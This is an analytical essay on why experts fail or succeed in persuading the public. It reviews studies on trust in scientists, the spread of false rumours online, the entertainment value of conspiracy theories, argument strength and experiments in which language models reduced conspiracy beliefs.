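### Competence, honesty and goodwill

People take an expert's word only if they believe the expert knows the answer, will report it honestly and means well. Cologna and colleagues asked about each belief separately.

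| Quality | Average (1 to 5) | Favourable answer | Unfavourable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | 78% think scientists are qualified | 5% |
| Honesty | 3.58 | 57% think most are honest | 11% |
| Goodwill | 3.55 | 56% think most care about people's well-being | 15% |

Very few people doubt that scientists are competent. About twice as many doubt their honesty and three times as many doubt their goodwill, and around 30 per cent chose the middle answer on each of those two questions. People rated scientists' openness to other views lower still, at an average of 3.33.

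Americans give similar answers. In Pew Research Center's *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (2024), 89 per cent described research scientists as intelligent, but only 65 per cent described them as honest and 45 per cent as good communicators. Almost half thought scientists feel superior to other people. Pew also regularly asks whether scientists will "act in the best interests of the public", which is mostly a question about goodwill. When the figure fell from 87 to 77 per cent, people may still have thought scientists just as clever as before.

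Most of the public, then, already accepts step (2). It is probably also true, at least when experts are compared with people in general. The doctors in the Swedish army data scored more than a standard deviation above average. But some of the leading promoters of unverified theories are experts themselves. Peter Duesberg, who argued for decades that HIV does not cause AIDS, was a distinguished molecular biologist at Berkeley. Both sides of that dispute included very intelligent people.

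The psychologists Susan Fiske and Cydney Dupree argued in 2014 that people see scientists as able but cold, and respect them without trusting them. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, they advised scientists to discuss what they know openly rather than try to persuade.

Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2024), in *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists*, tested whether people distrust scientists because they seem cold. They asked 2,780 Americans to each rate four of these types on competence, assertiveness, morality (being fair and just) and warmth (being caring and friendly), and to say how much they trusted them. Perceived morality predicted trust best (standardised coefficient 0.44), followed by competence (0.19). Warmth (0.08) and assertiveness (0.05) added little.

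A few of the ratings, all on seven-point scales, show the difference:

| Occupation | Competence | Morality | Warmth | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 5.70 | 4.68 | 4.04 | 4.28 |
| Climatologist | 5.77 | 5.44 | 5.15 | 5.04 |
| Mathematician | 6.33 | 5.48 | 4.22 | 5.27 |

Participants thought economists were about as competent as climatologists but less moral, and trusted them much less. They thought mathematicians were almost as cold as economists, yet trusted them a full point more. People seem willing to trust a cold expert if they think the expert is moral. Mathematicians also scored higher than economists on competence, but the regression, which accounts for all four ratings at once, supports the same conclusion.

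Competence may still be important despite these results. If nearly everyone thinks scientists are competent, differences in perceived competence can't explain much of the difference in trust. The study is also correlational, so people may think economists immoral because they already distrust them. There is some experimental support for ranking morality above competence, though. Jimmeka Guillory and Lisa Geraci found in 2013 that a correction of a false story worked better when it came from a source participants considered trustworthy, while the source's expertise made little difference.

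When people explain their distrust in their own words, they often mention politics. Some of the Germans and South Africans in *They never appear on TV*, a study of scientists in the public eye, suspected these scientists of hiding the truth for political reasons, and one wrote that "they usually push government agendas". The Financial Times' *The politics of trust in science* reports a poll in which three in ten people in Britain said science is too closely aligned with political causes. The suspicion has some basis, since the scientists in the same poll leaned left, though there were only 142 of them. People who can't check a scientist's measurements may reasonably wonder whether politics influenced them, even though a political lean doesn't make a measurement wrong.

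Distrust of this kind is not a sign of poor reasoning either. In *The role of epistemic trust and epistemic disruption in vaccine hesitancy*, Tanzer, Campbell and colleagues (2024) gave 705 British adults a questionnaire about mistrust, with questions such as whether people who rely too much on what others tell them tend to get hurt. Mistrustful people were more inclined to conspiracy thinking (a correlation of 0.30) but did as well as others on a test of cognitive reflection (a correlation of zero). The questionnaire measured mistrust of people in general, so the study doesn't show whether distrust of experts is also unrelated to reflection.

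Suspicion of an expert's motives can cancel whatever his intelligence would have achieved. Suppose a patient believes that drug companies pay her doctor to recommend vaccines. She would also suspect a cleverer doctor paid by the same companies, and might trust him even less because he is good with words. If she refuses a vaccine, we can't tell from that whether intelligence helps a persuader, because nobody has compared the two doctors.

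Much of the distrust of experts comes from things that no individual expert controls, such as a political party's attitude to universities or the way a hospital treated somebody's mother. In the Wellcome survey, 43 per cent of people with a lot of confidence in their country's hospitals and clinics had a lot of trust in science, compared with 26 per cent of people overall. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that winning trust is part of persuading, but an expert can fail to win it for these reasons without being a poor persuader.

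### Economists against the public

Some experiments seem to show that people give no weight to expertise. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion* (Meyers, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) builds on an earlier study by Johnston and Ballard. The researchers asked about 200 Americans how far they agreed with two statements about the economy. One was that trade with China makes most Americans better off. The other was that a return to the gold standard, under which a dollar would be worth a fixed amount of gold, would be better for the average American. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 5, saw how a hundred other people had answered, and then answered again.

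All participants saw the same figures, which came from a real panel of economists. On the gold standard, for example, 66 out of 100 people strongly disagreed and the other 34 disagreed. But the researchers told half the participants that these people were professional economists and the other half that they were members of the public.

Participants moved towards the majority opinion whether it came from economists or the public. They moved 0.17 points towards the economists and 0.11 towards the public on trade with China, and 0.31 and 0.13 points respectively on the gold standard. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Meyers and colleagues conclude that the source of the opinion made no difference. More than half of the participants said they trusted economists on economic policy, but these participants moved no further than the rest.

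That conclusion is stronger than this first study can support. By the reported statistics, the economists' advantage on the gold standard could plausibly be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.42 points, so economists may have moved people no further than the public did, or several times as far. But Johnston and Ballard had already found the same thing, and Meyers and colleagues found it again in a later study with five economic issues, so the case does not depend on one small sample.

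There are other reasons not to generalise from this experiment. Economists are among the least trusted of the 45 occupations that Gligorić and colleagues studied, so the result might not hold for marine biologists. A sensible person might well give some weight to a hundred members of the public with different politics all rejecting the gold standard, because such agreement would be remarkable. Most importantly, participants saw only a row of numbers and none of the economists' reasons, so the experiment tested whether people defer to experts, not whether experts' arguments persuade them.

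Meyers and colleagues suspected that people ignore experts because they overestimate their own knowledge. Most people think they know how a toilet works until they have to explain it step by step. Psychologists call this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. In the next experiments, participants rated their understanding of a topic, such as how trade with China affects the American economy, wrote the most detailed explanation they could, and rated their understanding again. They then saw what the economists or the public thought. This time they moved their views further towards the economists than towards the public.

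The exercise worked even when participants explained something unrelated to the economic question, which suggests it made them humbler in general. In the last experiment, a comparison group copied out text instead of explaining anything, and again gave economists' views no more weight than the public's.

The economists in these experiments had more influence after the exercise because the listeners had changed, while the economists themselves were no more intelligent or eloquent than before. An expert's influence therefore depends partly on whether listeners realise how much more the expert knows. People can easily accept that an economist is clever and still think they understand trade perfectly well themselves.

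### People who think they know already

Overconfidence also seems common among people who reject an established scientific finding. In 2022, Nicholas Light, Philip Fernbach and colleagues compared people's views on seven issues, including vaccines and genetically modified food, with how much they knew about science and how much they thought they knew about the issue. The people most opposed to the scientific consensus tended to score lowest on the knowledge test and rate their own understanding highest. The pattern was weaker on issues that divide people by party, where people's politics may already determine their views.

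This fits the economist experiments, but it can't show whether overconfidence or rejection of the consensus comes first. People may reject the consensus because they overrate their knowledge, or they may reject it for some other reason and come to feel like experts after a year of watching videos that support their view. If the second is more common, teaching people humility would help less than the experiments suggest. There is already some reason for caution, because later attempts failed to repeat a 2013 finding by Fernbach and others that explaining a policy in detail makes people's political views less extreme.

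Overconfident people are also a poor test of persuasive power. They often don't listen to the argument, because they don't think they have anything to learn.

### The disputes that experts have won

The argument relies on famous disputes, and a dispute usually becomes famous because experts have failed to settle it. Suppose scientists announce a hundred findings, and people accept ninety-five of them within a generation without much fuss. Someone who looks for public disputes about science will find the other five, and may wrongly conclude that experts never convince anyone.

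The forum comment *Are strong arguments persuasive by default?* cites cases of successful persuasion to argue the opposite, that people will usually accept a true conclusion if they pay attention to a strong and comprehensible argument for it. Nearly everyone knows that the earth is round. By the commenter's figures, the share of American adults who smoke has fallen from 42.4 to 11.6 per cent since the surgeon general's report on the dangers of smoking. The commenter infers that close to three-quarters of the people who would otherwise smoke "were persuaded not to".

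The smoking figures are weak evidence of how far experts persuaded people, because persuasion is only one of the things that change behaviour. Governments also taxed cigarettes, restricted advertising and banned smoking in offices and restaurants, so some people gave up because smoking had become expensive and inconvenient. Others never started because their friends didn't smoke. And many people who still smoke know that it is bad for them.

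A sceptic can also reply that these victories took a long time and had little to do with anyone's skill in argument. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in 1950, but the surgeon general's report did not appear until 1964, and smoking was still common decades later. Most people who accept the finding today have never seen the evidence. They learned it from a teacher, a doctor or the warning on the packet. Most children likewise accept that the earth is round because there is a globe in the classroom.

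The sceptic is probably right that accepted findings spread mostly through institutions, but someone had to convince the institutions first. Doctors, health ministers and textbook writers accepted the case against smoking before most of the public did, although tobacco companies were paying capable people to cast doubt on it. These smaller audiences had time to look at the evidence and some reason to get the answer right. So arguments may first persuade a few thousand people, and millions may then accept the finding because they trust those people. The final number of believers doesn't show how many were persuaded by argument and how many by trust, so the experts' successes are little better than their failures as evidence about persuasive power.

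Most experts also spend little time trying to persuade the public. An epidemiologist builds her career on papers written for other epidemiologists, and may give a couple of interviews a year. Her opponent may talk to a camera for three hours a day and lose his income if people stop watching, so he soon learns what holds their attention. In the 68-country survey, 83 per cent of people agreed that scientists should communicate with the public about science, but few scientists get much practice at it. If the opponent wins more followers, it may be because he has worked harder at it. A fairer test would give each of them an hour to change the same listener's mind.

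## What makes an idea spread apart from the reasons for it

According to step (5), an idea wins people over because of its appeal. Its appeal could lead people to believe it on thin evidence, or to repeat it to many others without arguing for it well.

### Spreading without much persuasion

Suppose 100 people believe a rumour and each of them brings in 1.1 new believers on average, who do the same in the next round. In the twentieth round, the rumour gains about 673 new believers (100 × 1.1²⁰). If each believer brings in 0.9 others instead, it gains about 12 (100 × 0.9²⁰). Over all twenty rounds, the rumour gains about 6,300 believers at the higher rate and about 790 at the lower one.

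The number of new believers each believer brings in is the number of people he tells multiplied by the share he convinces. If a believer in a juicy story tells eleven people and convinces one in ten, he brings in 1.1 new believers on average. If a believer in a dull but well-supported story convinces three in ten but tells only three people, he brings in 0.9. The dull story dies out even though the people telling it are three times as persuasive, because each of them brings in fewer than one new believer.

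Persuasive power matters in this example too. If the dull story convinced 37 per cent of its hearers instead of 30, each believer would bring in 1.11 others, and the story would spread slightly faster than the juicy one. When each believer brings in about one other, a small increase in either the number of hearers or the share convinced can decide whether an idea grows or fades.

No idea spreads at a constant rate for long, because believers run out of friends who haven't heard it. Liang (2021), in *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades*, also proposes that people influence each other less the further a message has travelled from its source.

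People sometimes share an idea for reasons that have little to do with the idea itself. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) examined 98 of the largest chains of sharing on Facebook. Some were pictures that users could repost with one tap. Another was the Ice Bucket Challenge for the nerve disease ALS, in which people posted a video of themselves pouring ice water over their heads and named friends to do the same. Chains that demanded more effort spread more slowly, but people were more likely to join in when staying out could hurt them socially. Someone may therefore take the challenge because friends publicly named them, without having any opinion about ALS.

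### True and false news on Twitter

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) is the best-known study of which claims people pass on. It covers about 126,000 *cascades* on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, where a cascade is a tweet and all its retweets. Six fact-checking organisations had ruled on the claims, and they agreed with one another at least 95 per cent of the time. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 per cent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

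The users who spread false claims had fewer followers than those who spread true ones, so larger audiences can't explain the difference. Automated accounts don't explain it either, because they sped up true and false claims about equally. With the original tweeter's follower count, activity and account age held constant, false claims were 70 per cent more likely to be retweeted than true ones.

A 70 per cent difference in the sharing rate can produce a much larger difference in the total number of people who share a claim. If each person who shared a true claim prompted 0.5 others to share it on average, the average cascade would include two people (1 ÷ (1 − 0.5)). If the rate were 70 per cent higher, at 0.85, the average cascade would include almost seven.

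Fact-checkers choose claims that somebody has doubted, so even the true claims in the sample had been in doubt. To check whether this selection biased the results, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students judge 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and the results were nearly identical. But a program had picked out these cascades as rumours too. The study therefore compares false rumours with true rumours, and we can't conclude from it that falsehood spreads faster than ordinary news.

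The study became famous for a stronger claim, that falsehood travels "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly than the truth". "Deeper" means through longer chains of people, and "more broadly" means through more people at the same step. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) found that false cascades had a different shape almost entirely because they were larger. A cascade of 10,000 people will usually contain longer chains than a cascade of 100, whatever it is about. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in shape almost disappeared. The same method still found differences between petitions, videos, pictures and news, so it can detect such differences where they exist.

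Juul explains why this would happen in *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?* In the simplest models of an epidemic, a more infectious disease is more likely to cause large outbreaks, but among outbreaks of exactly fifty people, it produces the same patterns of who infected whom as a less infectious one. True and false news seem to spread like two diseases that differ only in how infectious they are.

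The retweet chains were already uncertain because Twitter credits every retweet to the original poster, so researchers have to reconstruct who passed a message to whom. According to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), the errors grow with the size of the cascade. The number of people who retweeted a claim doesn't depend on that reconstruction.

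So the finding that false rumours are shared at a higher rate still holds, and this is the finding relevant to step (5). Stanford News' *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread* (2021) reports that the reasons for it are still unclear. Vosoughi and colleagues suspect novelty. They compared the rumours with what about 5,000 users had seen on Twitter in the previous sixty days, and the false rumours resembled it less than the true ones did. Replies to false rumours also expressed more surprise and disgust, while replies to true ones expressed more sadness, joy and trust. That would make sense, since people can make an invented story as surprising as they like, while a reporter is limited to what happened. The researchers don't claim to have shown that novelty caused the retweets.

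The study also did not measure what anyone believed, and some people retweet a story to laugh at it. False stories can do well individually and still be rare. *Reconstruction of the socio-semantic dynamics of political activist Twitter networks* covers 60 million tweets around the 2017 French presidential election. False stories averaged 27.3 shares each, compared with 7.12 for each article debunking one. All the false stories together had only 4,888 shares, about one tweet in 12,000, though the researchers may have missed many of them.

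### Threat and entertainment

A warning can be worth hearing even if it is probably false. Someone who believes a false rumor that a well is poisoned only has to walk to the next one, but ignoring a true one may be fatal. Stubbersfield, in *Morbid curiosity and conspiracy theories*, notes that conspiracy theories commonly stress the threat that the plotters pose. He connects them with morbid curiosity, the tendency to seek out information about danger, which is also associated with enjoying frightening films.

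There is good evidence that negative wording attracts attention. The website Upworthy used to show different visitors different headlines for the same story, and in 2023 Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed about 105,000 of these headlines. Each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the share of people who clicked by about 2.3 per cent. The effect on attention is small, and the visitors who clicked may not have believed the story.

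Entertainment seems to affect belief as well. In the first experiment in *The entertainment value of conspiracy theories* (van Prooijen, Ligthart and colleagues, 2021), 300 people in Britain read about the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris. Half read that somebody had set it on purpose and covered up the truth, and half read an equally long text that called it an accident. Readers of the conspiracy text found it more entertaining (3.42 compared with 2.72, on a scale from 1 to 5) and believed the theory more (2.84 compared with 1.72). A second experiment, about the death of the financier Jeffrey Epstein in jail, gave similar but weaker results.

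These two experiments can't separate the effect of entertainment from that of content, because the more entertaining text also told people that there was a conspiracy. A third experiment avoided this problem by using two texts that didn't mention a conspiracy. Five hundred Americans read about an election in an invented country, Contoria, in either lively or bureaucratic prose. Those who read the lively version thought it more likely that someone would rig the election (2.48 compared with 2.01). The difference is a little under half a standard deviation, which is large for a change of style, although both groups on average still thought a conspiracy unlikely.

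Even here, some of the effect may have come from the information in the texts. The lively text said the candidates were "extremely close" in the polls and seemed genuinely angry with each other. The dull one said they had comparable support and different views. A close, bitter election gives people more reason to cheat, so a sensible reader might be more suspicious of it regardless of the quality of the writing.

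In two further surveys, people who like intense experiences believed more conspiracy theories about their managers or famous events. But the link with a general tendency to see conspiracies everywhere was absent in one survey and weak in the other. Entertainment may increase belief in particular conspiracy theories more than it increases general suspicion.

### Ideas that fit what people already suspect

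European doctors bled their patients for some two thousand years. In his book *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that bloodletting caught on because people find it natural to think that an illness is something bad inside the body that has to come out. Learned theories, such as the ancient physician Galen's theory of bodily humours, then gave them a justification for it. Mercier doesn't credit the practice to Galen's authority, because many societies that had never heard of Galen also bled the sick.

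Vaccination goes against the same intuition, because it puts something that looks like the disease into a healthy child. According to Mercier, this is why some people have resisted it wherever doctors have introduced it, including in Victorian England, long before the internet. A doctor who recommends a vaccine has a harder time persuading people than a doctor who recommended bleeding did, even if he is just as clever and has far better evidence.

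Intuitions about causes may work in a similar way. Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka report in *The psychology of conspiracy theories* (2017) that conspiracy belief seems to be stronger when an event is very large and the official explanation seems too small for it. For example, one man with a rifle doesn't seem enough to explain the death of a president.

Vaccination is also a problem for step (5), because most people have accepted it and its appeal can't be the reason. Much of that acceptance must have come from trust in doctors, school requirements and the visible decline of smallpox, and some people may simply have gone along. So appeal does not always decide which idea people accept.

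It is also reasonable to rely on intuition by checking a claim against what one already thinks, and this usually gives the right answer about everyday matters. It fails with vaccines because people don't observe viruses in everyday life.

### Ideas that people have a use for

Sometimes people have already decided what they want and only lack a respectable reason for it. A man who doesn't want to give up his car, for example, would like to hear that climate scientists are exaggerating. Writers and broadcasters compete to supply such reasons in what the philosopher Dan Williams calls a marketplace of rationalizations, and their audiences reward them with money, attention or status.

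The market for rationalizations complicates the contrast between appeal and reasoning. Customers will prefer a rationalization that sounds well argued, because one that collapses when first questioned is not much use. An intelligent supplier should therefore do well. But he may change almost nobody's mind, since his customers already agreed with him. By the definitions used here, he has great reach and a persuasive effect close to zero, although he can make people harder for others to persuade.

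People also spread ideas for social reasons. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, Williams points out that only a tiny fraction of the more than two billion Christians go out and evangelise, which counts against the suggestion that religions spread because their doctrines tell believers to spread them. He thinks members of other groups put great effort into recruiting, even though their doctrine doesn't require it, because groups give status and trust to members who spend time promoting the group's beliefs. If so, someone may repeat an idea because of what his friends will think of him, even if the idea itself is quite boring.

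This argument rests mostly on a few broad observations, and it is hard to test because a sincere believer and one who wants status may behave identically. The inauguration photographs fit it fairly well, since the Trump voters who picked the smaller crowd gained only a chance to support their side.

### Why a popular falsehood needs no clever author

Suppose 10,000 people each start a rumour without knowing what will catch on. All but ten of the rumours fade within a week. The other ten happen to be frightening, funny or useful to somebody, and a million people hear them. Anyone who looks at those ten afterwards may conclude that the people who started them understood the public deeply, even though the audience determined which rumours spread.

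A rumour can improve further as people retell it. They forget the dull details and add better ones, and listeners repeat the versions they enjoy. The story that reaches a million people may be more gripping than anything its first author could have written.

Selection helps to explain how experts can lose arguments to people less intelligent than themselves. A popular theory about vaccines is the most successful of thousands, most of which nobody remembers. An epidemiologist who argues against it has to defend the one answer that the evidence supports. Even if she is much more persuasive than the person who thought of the theory, her answer may persuade fewer people than the theory does.

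But audiences select for more than thrills. Williams points out that Einstein's theories of relativity also spread rapidly from person to person among the physicists of the early twentieth century. He therefore sees little use in calling bad ideas "mind viruses", since good ideas spread the same way. Physicists kept relativity because it made correct predictions that they could check. Which ideas survive depends on what the audience wants and can judge. An audience that can recognise a good argument (the subject of the next section) will tend to keep ideas supported by good arguments.

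### Searching for appeal on purpose

If audiences select the catchiest of many ideas, a clever persuader could imitate the process by thinking of a hundred ways to put a point, working out which one people will like, and discarding the rest. Intelligence would then produce appeal, even though the two also compete. The forum exchange about a 200-word message for wild animals describes a hypothetical machine that does this on a vast scale.

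A persuader who relies on thought alone must be able to tell which messages will succeed. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested whether professionals can. They measured the persuasive effects of 172 real messages on 21 political issues, such as legalising marijuana and cancelling student debt, in an experiment with 23,167 people. They then asked 1,524 political professionals and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results.

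Political professionals and members of the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages would persuade people, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). The public overestimated how easy other people are to persuade, but after the researchers allowed for this, the professionals were not meaningfully better at picking the effective messages, even though 91 per cent of them said they were directly involved in developing messages. Neither experience nor expertise in an issue improved the predictions.

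The result is evidence against the idea that gifted campaigners simply know what will work. But every message in the test came from a professional source, so the obviously hopeless ones were probably missing. People who struggle to rank professional messages may still easily tell them from a beginner's. Predicting which messages will work is also a different skill from writing them, and nobody tested the professionals' intelligence.

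Experts have done better at some other forecasts. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and professionals in behavioural science predicted the effects of seven messages about face masks more accurately than laypeople, though every group overestimated how well the messages would work. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions* reports that practitioners were better at spotting the most effective attempts to change behaviour, and academics at spotting the least effective. So expertise sometimes helps, but relying on it would be risky.

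A persuader who can't predict what will work can still test it. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) analyzed 146 experiments in which left-leaning American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. In the 2020 presidential race, the average advertisement moved voting intentions by about 0.85 percentage points, and the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.34 points. Across all the races, it was common for an advertisement to be 50% more effective than average, or 50% less.

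Almost nothing about an advertisement reliably predicted whether it would succeed. The researchers coded whether each one was angry or enthusiastic, attacked the opponent, cited facts, or used an ordinary person as the speaker, among other things. Features associated with success in one set of elections usually weren't in the next.

If the effects in the presidential race follow a bell curve and a campaign can measure them perfectly, the best of ten advertisements would on average have an effect of about 1.4 points, and the best of a hundred about 1.7. Making ten advertisements and running the best one is therefore well worthwhile, but making ninety more would add only about 0.3 points. Hewitt and colleagues' simulations suggest that a typical Senate campaign should spend 10 to 13 per cent of its media budget on testing.

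This kind of search needs money and volunteers more than brilliance, so a dull campaign may beat a clever one that can't afford the testing. Intelligence could still help by supplying better and more varied messages, since testing can only pick the best of the messages it is given. It could also help the persuader measure the right thing. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, a study of messages written by language models, notes that people often like the messages that persuade them, but that making a message more likeable doesn't necessarily change anyone's attitude. A campaign that tests how much people like its messages may therefore choose ones that don't persuade.

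### Beliefs that people rarely act on

Mercier doubts that many conspiracy beliefs are deeply held. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he describes an employee who sees his boss shredding documents and has good reason to think that something terrible is going on. The employee will probably keep quiet because he fears for his job or even his life. People who say the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 believe that it is evil and all-powerful, yet they accuse it publicly without showing any fear that it will kill them.

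Mercier also uses Pizzagate as an example. Someone who really thought that a restaurant's staff were holding children captive would call the police or try to get the children out. One man did go there with a rifle in December 2016, and found no captives. Almost none of the other believers did anything similar, and Mercier mentions one who left the restaurant a one-star review.

He concludes that people often hold such beliefs idly, without connecting them to their other beliefs or their actions. This weakens the case for an idea's appeal as a rival to reasoning. If a belief will never have consequences for the listener, he has little reason to examine it, and an entertaining video may be enough to persuade him. We can't infer that the same video would persuade him to make a serious decision, such as selling his house.

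Van Prooijen and colleagues cite research that links some conspiracy beliefs to harmful behaviour, including vaccine refusal, less social distancing during the pandemic and even crime. Mercier could answer that a parent who already fears the needle looks for a theory to justify refusing the vaccine, so the theory changes little. This is probably true of some parents, but others may have been undecided until they heard the theory, and a correlation between belief and refusal can't show how many parents are in each group. Refusing a vaccine is also as easy as staying at home, so even a shallow belief might be enough to sway a parent.

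## When good reasoning changes minds

Psychologists have tested whether good reasons persuade people more than bad ones by giving similar people better or worse arguments for the same conclusion. The better arguments are often more persuasive, which would not happen if people believed claims only for their appeal. But an argument can seem stronger than it is, so the listeners may be responding to something other than the quality of the reasoning.

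Sometimes the reasons people hear for a conspiracy theory are false. If three engineers had confessed to faking the moon landing, that would be strong evidence that it was faked, so a listener who believes a made-up report of such confessions isn't reasoning badly. Other reasons are true but prove very little. The flag does seem to ripple in photographs taken on the moon, where there is no wind. That sounds damning to anyone who doesn't know that the flag hung from a horizontal rod and was still creased from the journey.

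Good reasoning can also seem weak, especially when it takes a page of statistics to set out.

### When people weigh arguments

In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the *elaboration likelihood model*. Elaboration is the thinking a listener does about a message, such as looking for objections or comparing it with what they already know. According to the model, people who are able and motivated to think about a message respond mainly to the strength of its arguments. People who are tired, distracted or uninterested rely more on surface cues, such as the speaker's credentials or the number of arguments.

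Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman published the classic test in 1981. Students heard a proposal to make everyone pass a big exam in their main subject before graduating. Half learned that the exam might start the following year, so they would have to take it themselves, and half that it might start in ten years. Some heard strong arguments based on data from universities that already had such an exam, while others heard weak ones based on anecdotes and personal opinions. The researchers also attributed the proposal to either a national commission on higher education or a high-school class.

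Strong arguments persuaded the students who might have to sit the exam much more than weak ones did, and the source made little difference to them. For the other students, the source mattered more than the arguments. This is a problem for step (5), because the students with the most to lose paid the most attention to the reasons for an extra exam, though few of them can have found the idea appealing.

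However, researchers in this tradition usually decide which arguments are strong by testing them on other students and keeping the ones that prompt mostly favourable thoughts. The experiment therefore shows that attentive listeners respond to arguments that seem strong to people like them, but it can't show that they would notice a hidden flaw. A large project in 2016 failed to replicate a related finding, that people who enjoy thinking are more sensitive to argument strength, although the effect reappeared in later studies with better materials.

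Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, used the language model GPT-4 to test whether getting people to think harder, or fitting the message to them, makes persuasion more effective. About 3,700 Americans took part in two experiments, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. The model argued against each participant's own position in one of four ways:

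- It wrote one general message.
- It wrote one message that drew on the participant's personal traits and beliefs.
- It argued with the participant over six turns.
- It held a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it drew out the participant's own reasons for changing their mind and supplied no arguments itself.

The general message, the personalised message and the argument worked about equally well, although the researchers had expected the general message to work least well and the interview best. Most effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. The interview was often the weakest of the four, and on immigration it had no reliable effect. The experiments could have detected differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so any benefit from personalising the message or from conversation was probably small.

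Argyle and colleagues suggest that theories of elaboration may need revision or even replacement. But under the elaboration likelihood model, more thought helps strong arguments and hurts weak ones, so it doesn't always help a persuader. These experiments deliberately kept the arguments much the same throughout. People who cared about immigration may also have thought hard about a single message. The researchers themselves warn that a short online chat is only one way to make people think.

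The results cast more doubt on the idea that a machine could win people over by studying each of them. Giving the model a listener's party, religion and age seems to have made it hardly any more persuasive.

### Answers that listeners can check

The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis argued in 1986 that a group will adopt a right answer if the problem has high *demonstrability*, meaning that listeners can readily see an answer is right once someone explains it. They listed four conditions for demonstrability. The members must accept the same rules, such as those of arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. Those who are wrong must know enough to recognise the right answer when they hear it, and the person who is right must have the ability, time and will to explain it.

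A puzzle often used in this research meets all four. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people say there is no way to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But if she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. The answer is yes either way, and explaining why takes about ten seconds.

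Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave people arguments against their own answers to reasoning problems. Many of those who were wrong switched to the right answer, while hardly anyone switched to a wrong one. The most confident people were as likely to switch as the least confident. In further experiments, adults and ten-year-olds worked on problems alone and then in groups. A member with the right answer nearly always convinced the rest, even when another member was more confident. Many of the people they convinced could then solve a new problem of the same kind, so they had understood the argument and not just given in.

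Good reasoning doesn't change minds on questions whose answers people can't check. Someone who knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra has no argument to offer a group that thinks it is Sydney. Laughlin and his colleagues found that on questions of general knowledge, a group usually adopts the right answer only if at least two members support it. On matters of judgement, such as the proper length of a prison sentence, the group usually adopts the majority's view.

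The difference is large even in small groups. Suppose each of five people has a 20 per cent chance of knowing the answer. If one person who knows it can convince the others, the group will be right 67 per cent of the time. If it takes two, the figure falls to 26 per cent. The group seems to reason much better when its members can check each other's answers.

Most disputes about conspiracy theories are more like the question about Australia. A believer can understand an engineer's claim that steel loses about half its strength at 600 degrees, but he can't test it from his chair. On this account, we would expect arguments to do little to change believers' minds.

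### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists have expected the same for a different reason. If a conspiracy theory gives someone a sense of control, or of being special, they may explain away any fact. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier attempts had failed because the facts they used didn't address each believer's own reasons. People believe the same theory for different reasons, and a leaflet can't answer all of them, but a language model can respond to whatever reason the believer gives.

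The researchers recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, summed up the theory in a sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The model then tried to talk the participant out of the theory over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group chatted with the model about something else, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

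Belief fell by 21 per cent in the first experiment and 19 per cent in the second, compared with 1 and 3 per cent in the control groups. Relative to the control groups, discussing the theory lowered belief by 16.8 and 12.3 points. In the first experiment, 27 per cent of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Belief fell less, by about 6 points, among people who said the theory was extremely important to their view of the world.

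The researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, and belief had not risen again. Even if everyone who dropped out had returned to their original rating, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. Belief in fifteen other conspiracy theories also fell, by 3 points on average, and most of that drop lasted.

A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 of them true and one misleading. The conversations also seem not to have weakened true beliefs. About one participant in eighty, or roughly two dozen people, named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's secret mind-control experiments, and their belief did not fall significantly. With so few people, the estimate of their change in belief is very rough, but it differs significantly from the estimate for everyone else.

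The psychologist Robbie Sutton doubts that the experiment refutes the older theories. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, he compares a conspiracy theory to junk food, which leaves people hungry, and says the longings that led people to the theory remain. Most participants also still believed their theory afterwards, according to the article. Both points are fair, but if those longings were strong enough to restore the belief, some sign of that would probably have appeared within two months.

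The participants were also paid online survey takers who were willing to talk to a chatbot. Someone who runs a flat-earth group might have left the conversation.

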